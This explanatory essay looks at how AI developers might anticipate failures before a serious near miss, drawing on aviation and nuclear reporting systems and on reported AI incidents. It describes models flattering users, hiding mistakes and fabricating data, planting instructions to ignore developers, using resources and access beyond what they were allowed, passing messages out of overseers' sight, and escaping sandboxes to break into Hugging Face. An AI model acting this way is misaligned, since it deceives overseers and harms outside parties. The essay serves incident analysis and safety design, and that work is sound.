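# Designing AI safety processes before the first serious near miss

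## Near misses and how organisations learn from them

Much of safety engineering responds to accidents. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find out why, and a regulator writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also study near misses, events that almost became accidents, because these can expose the same weaknesses without the deaths. Companies that build advanced AI have a short history to draw on, and some of the harms they worry about have never occurred. It is an open question whether they can find out how their systems will fail, and guard against those failures, before the first serious near miss.

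### The email agent and the basic terms

Suppose a company has built an AI email agent but has not yet released it. The agent can open every message and attachment in a user's mailbox, including very old ones and those sent by strangers. It can reply under the user's name without asking first, attach files from the mailbox and copy in other addresses. It cannot pay bills or open files elsewhere, but many online services send password-reset links by email, so access to a mailbox can lead to other accounts.

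The agent could most obviously hurt its user, by leaking a private letter or agreeing to something the user never wanted. It could also hurt people who wrote to the user in confidence and people who only appear in the messages, such as the patients of a doctor who uses the agent. After release, every copy would have the same flaws.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | A state of a system that can lead to harm under certain further conditions | The agent reads strangers' messages and can also send out private files |
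| Failure mode | A particular way in which a system or a safeguard can go wrong | The agent treats a sentence in an incoming message as an order from its user |
| Incident | An unplanned event in which a system did harm or broke a limit that people had set for it | The agent sends the user's medical letter to a salesman |
| Near miss | An event that could have led to a specified harm but did not, through luck or a late catch | The agent sends the letter to a mistyped address, and the message bounces |
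| Precursor | An earlier, smaller event that shows part of the path to a later accident | In testing, the agent quotes a line from one person's message in a reply to another |
| Safeguard | A technical or organisational measure that prevents, detects or limits a failure | The mail server holds every reply with an attachment until the user approves it |
| Anticipatory design | Building safeguards against failures that people have reasoned out but that have not yet happened to the organisation | The company adds the hold before release, because an engineer has worked out how a letter could leak |
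| Reactive fix | A safeguard or rule that an organisation adds because a failure has already happened | The company adds the hold after a letter has leaked |

Anticipatory design and a reactive fix can produce the same safeguard, as the last two rows show. They differ in when the company builds it and what prompts the work.

Terminology varies between sources. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004), some people reserve "precursor" for the events immediately before an accident, while others include shifts in an organisation's culture. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses "AI incident" for actual harm and "AI hazard" for potential harm. By those definitions, an agent breaking a limit without hurting anyone would probably count as a hazard.

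An event is a near miss only relative to a particular harm. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding Accident Precursors* describes a precursor as having "some, but not all, of the ingredients of a more undesirable situation", which leaves open what the worse situation is. Suppose the email agent obeys a stranger's message and forwards the user's address book, then tries to forward a password-reset link that has already expired. The same event is an accident with respect to data theft and a near miss with respect to the takeover of the user's bank account. The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was likewise both an incident in itself and a near miss relative to worse outcomes. Anyone who reports a near miss therefore has to name the harm. Otherwise a company could make almost any incident sound like a lucky escape by comparing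 it with something worse.

### Aviation: voluntary reports

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

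The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, responded by funding a national reporting system and asking NASA to run it. NASA was a sensible choice because it neither investigates nor punishes pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. It takes voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

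NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. Two analysts screen it within five working days. Staff group it with other reports of the same event, and an analyst may call the reporter to clarify details. Staff then remove everything that could identify the reporter, send back a strip of the form as proof of filing, and destroy the original. If the report describes a continuing danger, analysts alert whoever can remove it.

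Many of the resulting changes are small. After an alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport committed to enlarging a painted X and moving it closer to the runway edge. Another alert led the FAA to find that the pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for a holding pattern. The reports have also had larger effects. NASA says they contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical phases of flight.

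People report their own mistakes partly because the FAA waives fines and licence suspensions for those who file within ten days of an inadvertent violation. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Nobody can credit a measured fall in deaths to the system, so the case for it rests on its long record of corrected charts, procedures and rules.

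NASA also has no authority to correct anything itself, and a collision over Washington showed how much depends on the people who have it. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then went through earlier records. Between October 2021 and December 2024, they found, there were 944,179 commercial operations at the airport and 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters (Michigan Public, 2025). In 85 of these events, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

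The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told reporters that the data came from a voluntary reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time, according to FlightGlobal. Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026) reports that a working group formed after a 2013 near miss at the same location had recommended removing or relocating the route the helicopter was using. Local controllers had also raised concerns, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Thousands of events were on file, but the FAA had no agreed standard for when a close encounter required action. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends that the FAA write an objective definition of a close encounter and keep a public database of such encounters.

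### Nuclear power: scoring the distance to an accident

American reactor operators have less choice about reporting, because federal rules require them to report certain kinds of fault and shutdown to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor Program relies mainly on these reports. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme's origin to a 1978 review committee, which urged the agency to analyse precursors as they occurred, and to the inquiry after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

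The specified harm is damage to the reactor core. For each plant the NRC has a risk model, which maps the combinations of equipment failure and human error that would end in a damaged core. An analyst marks as failed whatever really did fail, then calculates how likely the remaining defences were to fail as well. The calculation takes two forms:

- If something disturbed the plant, such as a sudden shutdown, the score is the probability of core damage given that this event occurred.
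- If equipment was out of order but nothing called on it, the score is the increase in the probability of core damage over the period when it was unavailable.

An event normally counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand. The threshold can be higher for disturbances, because the NRC also compares them with a standard loss of cooling at the same plant. A frightening event may have been far from causing the harm in question. In March 2024, for example, a transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana caught fire, and the fire brigade needed 41 minutes to put it out. The event scored six in a million, below that plant's threshold of eighteen in a million, so it was not a precursor.

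Nuclear plant operators filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screeners set aside 141 of them, and analysts found nine precursors among the other 24. A tenth precursor came from an inspection. Over the decade to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them made up about 65 percent of the total calculated risk, which counting events without scoring them would not have shown.

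A power fault at the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois shows how one event can change designs across an industry. On 30 January 2012 an insulator broke in the yard where the plant connects to the grid, and the plant lost one of the three phases of its incoming electricity. The automatic protection could not detect this fault, so it left the plant connected to the bad supply, and the pumps that cool vital equipment stopped. After eight minutes operators cut the connection by hand, and the emergency diesel generators started. They had about 13 minutes before the seals on the main coolant pumps would have run short of water.

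Correia (2013), in *Transmittal of Final Byron Station Unit 2 Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis*, put the probability of core damage at about 1 in 10,000. Other ways of estimating operator error gave probabilities from 2 in 100,000 to 3 in 1,000, so the first figure is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

In July 2012 the NRC announced a bulletin asking the operators of all 104 working reactors to describe their electrical designs within 90 days (NRC, 2012). Their answers showed that the weakness was widespread. The rest of this account comes from a notice in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal. The industry promised new detection systems by the end of 2017, but in trials some of these raised false alarms that would have disconnected healthy power lines. The deadline slipped twice. From 2019 plants could choose an alarm and a manual response instead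 of automatic disconnection, and about 65 percent of operating reactors did so. The NRC closed the matter in March 2023, eleven years after the event.

The event itself and the NRC's power to demand answers triggered the fix. The final precursor score cannot have done so, because it came nine months after the bulletin. Scoring is more useful for ranking events across the industry and improving the risk models.

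Both systems rely on a large supply of similar events. Airliners fly the same approaches thousands of times, and reactors share enough design features that a broken insulator in Illinois can be informative elsewhere. Both systems also need honest reports, which the FAA encourages with leniency and the NRC requires by law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Someone must also be obliged to act on the reports, and the arrangements around Washington failed at this step. The email agent has no users yet, so its developer has no supply of similar events to learn from.

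### How an AI developer works

A frontier AI developer builds the most capable general-purpose models. It trains a model by adjusting billions of numerical settings, first so that the model predicts text well and then so that it follows instructions and completes tasks. Engineers have to discover much of the resulting behaviour by testing, because they do not write it line by line. Before release, staff and sometimes outside specialists evaluate what the model can do and how it behaves. Some of this is red teaming, in which testers try to make the system or its safeguards fail. Employees often use a new model in their own work during this period, so an incident can happen before any customer has access. After release, the developer monitors use and can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers.

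Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that typically sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model requires particular safeguards. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) list Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the most prominent early examples, and note that thirteen more developers agreed in 2024 to publish their own. They found that, as of early 2025, these frameworks generally lacked a systematic way of identifying risks and a defined level of acceptable risk. Aviation has had such a level for decades. The FAA allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

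Campos and colleagues also argue that developers can do much of the work before the final training run, including writing out scenarios of harm and setting thresholds. Developers would still need to measure the finished model and search it for surprises. Starting early would let the email agent's developer question whether the agent needs to be able to send attachments, before anyone has built a product around that ability.

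### Four questions to ask of a method

A developer at this stage has several methods to choose from, and four questions help in judging each of them.

1. Does it find failure modes? People who use the method should come away with specific ways of failing that they would otherwise have missed. "The agent might leak data" is too vague to count.
2. Does it find the ones that matter? Forty notes about clumsy wording are worth less than the discovery that a stranger can give the agent orders. Judging this requires some estimate of how likely and how severe each failure would be.
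3. Does it change the design? Somebody has to add the hold on attachments, remove a permission or delay the release. A document that leaves the agent as it was has not protected anyone.
4. Does it reduce harm? This is the hardest to answer, because a leak that never happens leaves no record, and a new product has no earlier rate of leaks for comparison. A safeguard can also bring harms of its own, for instance if it holds back an urgent reply to a doctor.

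## What AI labs fixed only after something went wrong

The email agent's developer can at least study other companies' incidents. Since 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have published several accounts of what their models did wrong and what the companies changed afterwards. The same five questions apply to each case:

- Had anyone described the failure in print before it happened?
- Had testers or staff raised it?
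- Which safeguard existed at the time?
- How long did the fix take?
- Did the fix cover the whole class of failure, or only the one instance?

To illustrate the last question, suppose the email agent leaks a medical letter to a salesman. Blocking the salesman's address fixes only that instance, while holding every attachment until the user approves it covers the class of leaks through attachments.

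### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each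 of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI tested the update with automated evaluations of ability and behaviour, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. The trial users liked the new version, which is unsurprising because people tend to like flattery.

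OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". Researchers were already working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers also said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

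By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Besides restoring the old version, OpenAI announced changes meant to prevent similar problems. It said it would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and user trials looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

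Whether this was enough is disputed. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, argues that GPT-4o appears to have been a major driver of delusions and suicides among users even after the rollback. Its author describes writing it furiously in an afternoon, so it is weak evidence about causes. But it points to a real gap in the fix, because the restored version had also launched without a sycophancy test.

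### Claude on other people's computers

Anthropic tests the hacking skills of its Claude models by having them try to break into simulated computer systems. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude had reached real systems in some of these tests. Anthropic says it told Claude in every case that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The internet was in fact available because Anthropic and an outside partner in the tests had misunderstood each other. When Claude's search led it to real systems, it treated them as part of the exercise.

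Somebody had clearly intended the tests to be isolated, since the instructions described them as having no internet access. But the tests were still connected, and the false description made matters worse by giving the model a reason to treat whatever it found as a legitimate target.

Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The transcripts contained a further incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic learned of about seven months after it happened in January 2026.

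Anthropic's fixes went well beyond the tests that had failed. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

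A milder failure on real websites became known in October. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and had never reached investigators.

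The model's false homicide tip was an incident, and it was also a near miss because detectives could have wasted time on it. A spam check on the police site, which Anthropic had no part in, prevented that. Most of the 81 days seem to have passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it.

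Anthropic had already seen Claude Opus 4.6 send emails without permission in tests, which it described in a February 2026 report covered in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the document it published on Haiku 4.5's testing, describes how it also examined that model's behaviour in autonomous work before release. But the hazard was visible from the task alone, because some web pages contain forms, and some forms go to people who act on what they receive.

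The police tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, obtained data that required a payment or an access token, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic groups most of this behaviour under "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The company says the cases had minimal impact, and the Philadelphia police confirmed this for one of them. Outsiders have little means of checking the others because Anthropic withholds most of the organisations' names to protect them, which is a reasonable precaution.

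Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A model without a connection cannot submit a form, whatever its training, so the second measure prevents this whole class of incident in those evaluations. Agents that customers run on the live web need a connection, so safety there depends more on the training change, whose effect is harder to predict.

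### OpenAI's disclosures of September 2026

On 4 September 2026, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. It said it would publish rules for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended.

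The rules appeared on 16 September, along with six more disclosures. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, list them:

- An unreleased model inserted instructions into its own summaries of earlier work, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to hide mistakes, made up missing historical data and covered up mismatches between versions of a source.
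- A model that could not retrieve some earnings figures searched public code for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts and finally fabricated the figures.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services, once in October and once in January, without asking the user.
- Models used an internal software store as a message board, passing requests and answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate.
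- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting services so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions said to use only local files.

The first two of these had a clear precedent. A year earlier, OpenAI had worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, on tests for "scheming", in which a model hides its misalignment. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several companies' models. OpenAI had therefore already described concealment in print and was working to reduce it when a new generation of models showed the same behaviour.

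OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the six reports cover behaviour observed "in the last six months", but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident, a public upload, to October, eleven months before publication. Both can be right if OpenAI didn't notice the October upload until the following spring. In that case, the January upload happened before anyone had learned from the first.

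Under the new process, any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer. The company may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, and may withhold details for security or legal reasons. Employees who think reviewers have wrongly kept a case private can take it to senior leadership.

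OpenAI already had some of these processes. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 2026) gives staff a way to report AI safety concerns, and a section of its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers investigating critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. OpenAI has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the code's requirements: a first report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution.

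OpenAI's deadlines of about eight and 16 calendar days are similar to those in the European code, but the reports differ in who reads them and what they cover. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that reports under the European code go to regulators and not to the public. The code covers serious security breaches and serious harm, and thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki do not clearly count as either. OpenAI's process also covers precursors, so it includes incidents like this one.

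One weakness is that OpenAI decides for itself what to publish, whereas American pilots report to an outside body, NASA. Another is that the slowest track is generally for complex cases involving third parties, so the people who most deserve a prompt warning may wait longest for the full account.

A reporting process alone also doesn't stop an agent from uploading a file. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts have cautioned that basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, partly agreed, saying that the models had improved faster than the company expected but that it could also change some things internally.

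### How many of the failures were foreseen?

| Failure | Described beforehand? | Raised by testers or staff? | Safeguard at the time | Time taken | Reach of the fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o flatters users (April 2025) | Yes, in OpenAI's own Model Spec | Yes, in staff discussions and as testers' unease | Many launch tests, none for flattery | Two days to a first patch, four to full withdrawal | Withdrawal: the instance. New launch rules: the class |
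| OpenAI models upload files to public sites (October 2025 onwards) | In part: one set of instructions ruled it out | Unknown | In one case, an instruction to use only local files | Eleven months from the first case to disclosure | Reporting of the class |
| Claude reaches real systems in hacking tests (January 2026 onwards) | In part: the tests were meant to be isolated | Unknown | A statement that there was no internet access | About seven months to find the January case | The class, through monitoring and rules for partners |
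| OpenAI models hide mistakes during training (disclosed September 2026) | Yes, in OpenAI's research of 2025 | Yes, by the same researchers | Tests and training against scheming | Unknown | Reporting of the class |
| Claude sends police a false tip (July 2026) | In part: Anthropic had reported unauthorised emails | Unknown | Pre-release tests, and the police site's spam check | 81 days until the police knew | The class in internal tests, through loss of web access |
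| OpenAI agents fill a dormant wiki (disclosed September 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 12 days from outside report to new rules | Reporting of the class |

None of the six failures was clearly unforeseen. The flattery is the clearest example of one that a company foresaw and did not act on. OpenAI had a written rule against it but no launch test for it, and overrode a warning from testers. OpenAI also foresaw the hidden mistakes and acted, but not effectively enough. In three other cases, people had anticipated the general kind of failure but not the particular event. There is too little public evidence about the wiki case to classify it.

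A possible seventh case comes from an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor. It describes GPT-5.6 Sol deleting users' files and whole databases in July 2026, after OpenAI had warned of such risks (OECD, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, 2026). If the summary is accurate, OpenAI foresaw this failure too and relied at least partly on its customers to guard against it.

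Several of the safeguards that failed were only statements or instructions given to the model. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access. OpenAI told its agents to use only local files. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The email agent's developer could make the same mistake by relying on an instruction never to send an attachment without asking. A hold on the mail server would work even if the agent ignored that instruction.

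Almost any AI failure can be called "foreseen", because people have published so many warnings that somebody can usually find one that matches. When OpenAI reported in July 2026 that an internal model built for very long tasks had misbehaved, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, called it a victory for the forum LessWrong, since everything was going as predicted. That may be fair, but a developer needs to know which of the many predictions to spend money on. Judging foresight would require a list of warnings written down in advance, including the ones that never came true. The GPT-4o case is less open to this objection than the others, because the warning came from the company's own staff and concerned that model.

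### What the record leaves out

The cases above are a poor sample of all failures because they include only those that people noticed and published. Which failures are found depends heavily on who is searching. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again. Four in 481 million is not an accident rate, because much of the work in the pool had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic published the police tip and the related cases a month later, and it considers them a different and much less severe kind of behaviour.

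Outsiders found some of the other incidents. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had made crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June 2026. Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). Transluce said the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to them. A similar attempt on a server with poor records would probably have gone undetected.

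The number of recorded incidents also depends on how much attention they get. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it had told to break out of a test environment had also posted details of its method on public websites, without being asked. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue, did not create an entry for this until 30 July. Its editors note that coverage of the event had mostly concerned the model's hacking ability. By late July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and unrequested actions of this kind had become news. The cluster of disclosures between July and October 2026 therefore reflects harder searching as well as the models' behavior, and a company that never searches its transcripts will have fewer incidents on its public record than Anthropic.

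The table omits failures that somebody prevented, which especially distorts the count of foreseen failures. Suppose the email agent's engineers think of 100 ways it could fail and properly guard against 95. The other five happen, along with one that nobody had thought of. The public record would show six incidents, five of them foreseen and neglected, and the company would look careless even though it had dealt with 95 percent of what it foresaw. The table therefore shows that some foreseen failures still happen, but not what share of them do.

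Prevented failures occasionally leave evidence. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had voiced safety concerns. ABC News reports that the company weighed the model's leap in ability against its unauthorised behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI had overruled testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o, so the delay is some evidence that its process had changed. Nobody can say what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if OpenAI had released it on time.

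### The case for fixing things afterwards

A reactive fix addresses a failure that has already happened, so nobody has to argue about whether the risk is real or rank it against many others. The incident also usually shows where the safeguard should go. The fix can take little time or effort. OpenAI needed two days to notice and soften the flattery in a ChatGPT update, and about two more to withdraw the update.

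Some failures would also have been hard to find before people used the models. The flattery seems to have come from several changes that looked beneficial individually, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of changes. People had also begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI says it had not seen as much of even a year earlier. The company concluded that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real use would always reveal some problems. The case of the long-running internal model in July 2026 supports this, because OpenAI had allowed only limited, monitored use inside the company, and that use still exposed behaviour its existing evaluations had missed.

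This defence is strongest when people notice the failure quickly and can undo the damage. People noticed the problem with the GPT-4o update quickly because millions were talking to the model and complaining. OpenAI could undo only part of the damage, since it could restore the old model but could not take back advice that people had already acted on. The police tip and the January hacking test took months to surface because nobody affected knew that an AI model was involved. Fixing things afterwards was still easy for Anthropic in those cases, but outsiders who had never agreed to take part in a test bore part of the risk.

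## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the warnings before it

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another outsider that had never agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its own models were responsible, although its staff had already seen parts of the problem in May, June and early July. The case casts doubt on the idea that an organisation will recognise its first serious near miss when it happens.

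### What staff saw and what they decided

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI runs it without some of its usual safeguards to measure the most a model can do. Each agent works in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. The sandboxes' only connection out was to an internal store of software packages that agents sometimes need to install.

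In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in this store, and some also reached the internet through it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident that the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run.

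The agents then overloaded the store, which crashed late on 4 July. While repairing it the next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new board.

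The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without help, according to the public broadcaster KQED, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to stop the ExploitGym runs. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

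On 29 September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the intrusion, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing (copy in The Straits Times, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security followed, according to a paragraph of the article reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

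The reporters saw the emails themselves, but they relied on the employees for the claim that nothing changed. According to a Chinese summary of the article, 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, but that it needs to improve its safety work faster.

### Which event was the first near miss?

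The answer depends on which harm is meant. In the table, the harm is a break-in at an outside company, and the events come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date (2026) | Event | Relation to a break-in at an outside company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 April | An agent writes a file of its own to the package store, the first known case | A distant precursor at most |
| 8 May | An agent whose task depends on files it cannot reach tries to get onto the internet, and fails | Precursor |
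| 13 May | An agent in a run with permitted internet access uses a stranger's leaked Hugging Face key to look for a file | Precursor, and a small incident in itself |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store. In an unrelated project, other agents use leaked keys to create pages and programs on Hugging Face | Near miss |
| 26–27 June | Agents take control of the store, and an alert goes off | Near miss |
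| 5 July | Staff discover that control while repairing the store | Near miss, with a late catch that held for about two days |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | Accident |

The events of 26 May are the strongest candidate for the first near miss. Some agents had internet access that OpenAI had tried to block, and others were already using strangers' keys to act on Hugging Face, which was an actual incident for the keys' owners. OpenAI has no evidence that the second group's activity led to the July intrusion, but together the two groups had most of what the later attackers used.

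Someone who cares more about decisions than about events might choose 27 June, when security staff first looked at the message board, the route into the network and the test that was producing both. They then had two weeks to act.

The table omits the employees' emails because they described a hazard rather than an event, but they did identify the missing safeguard. OpenAI had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the software using lessons from the incident. An alert also has to lead to a decision, and an accurate alert on 27 June had not led to one.

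Several things kept people from seeing the earlier events as near misses. The leaders who handled the July outage had not heard of the message board, although one team had seen it in May and another had found it in June. OpenAI says the behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, so it was unclear who should handle it. People may also have misread the behaviour because agents taking a hacking test are supposed to attack things.

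Escapes had also become familiar at OpenAI. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an employee says that "related incidents have been happening for a while" and that staff patched the holes as they found them. The repairs of 5 and 6 July likewise closed only the route the agents had used, and the agents soon found another.

Like the FAA with the close encounters over Washington, OpenAI had no clear rule for when to act. It left the decision to stop a test to whoever was on call. Before testing starts, the email agent's developer could set a rule that if the agent sends anything to an address outside the test, the test stops until a named person has found out why. Without such a rule, a company that plans to act after its first serious near miss may not notice that it has had one.

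### Was the intrusion itself a near miss?

For Hugging Face, the intrusion was an accident. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained working credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, as a base for the attack. OpenAI was a victim as well. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

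OpenAI calls the event a "warning shot". That phrase usually means nobody was hit, so it makes sense here only relative to a worse harm. Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done far more damage. Even relative to that harm, "precursor" is more accurate than "near miss", because the agents were trying to pass a test and nothing suggests that they came close to attacking a hospital and failed to do so only by luck. But they did show that hundreds of agents can organise an attack that no human ordered, which would be a step in many worse accidents.

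### Misaligned models or poor security?

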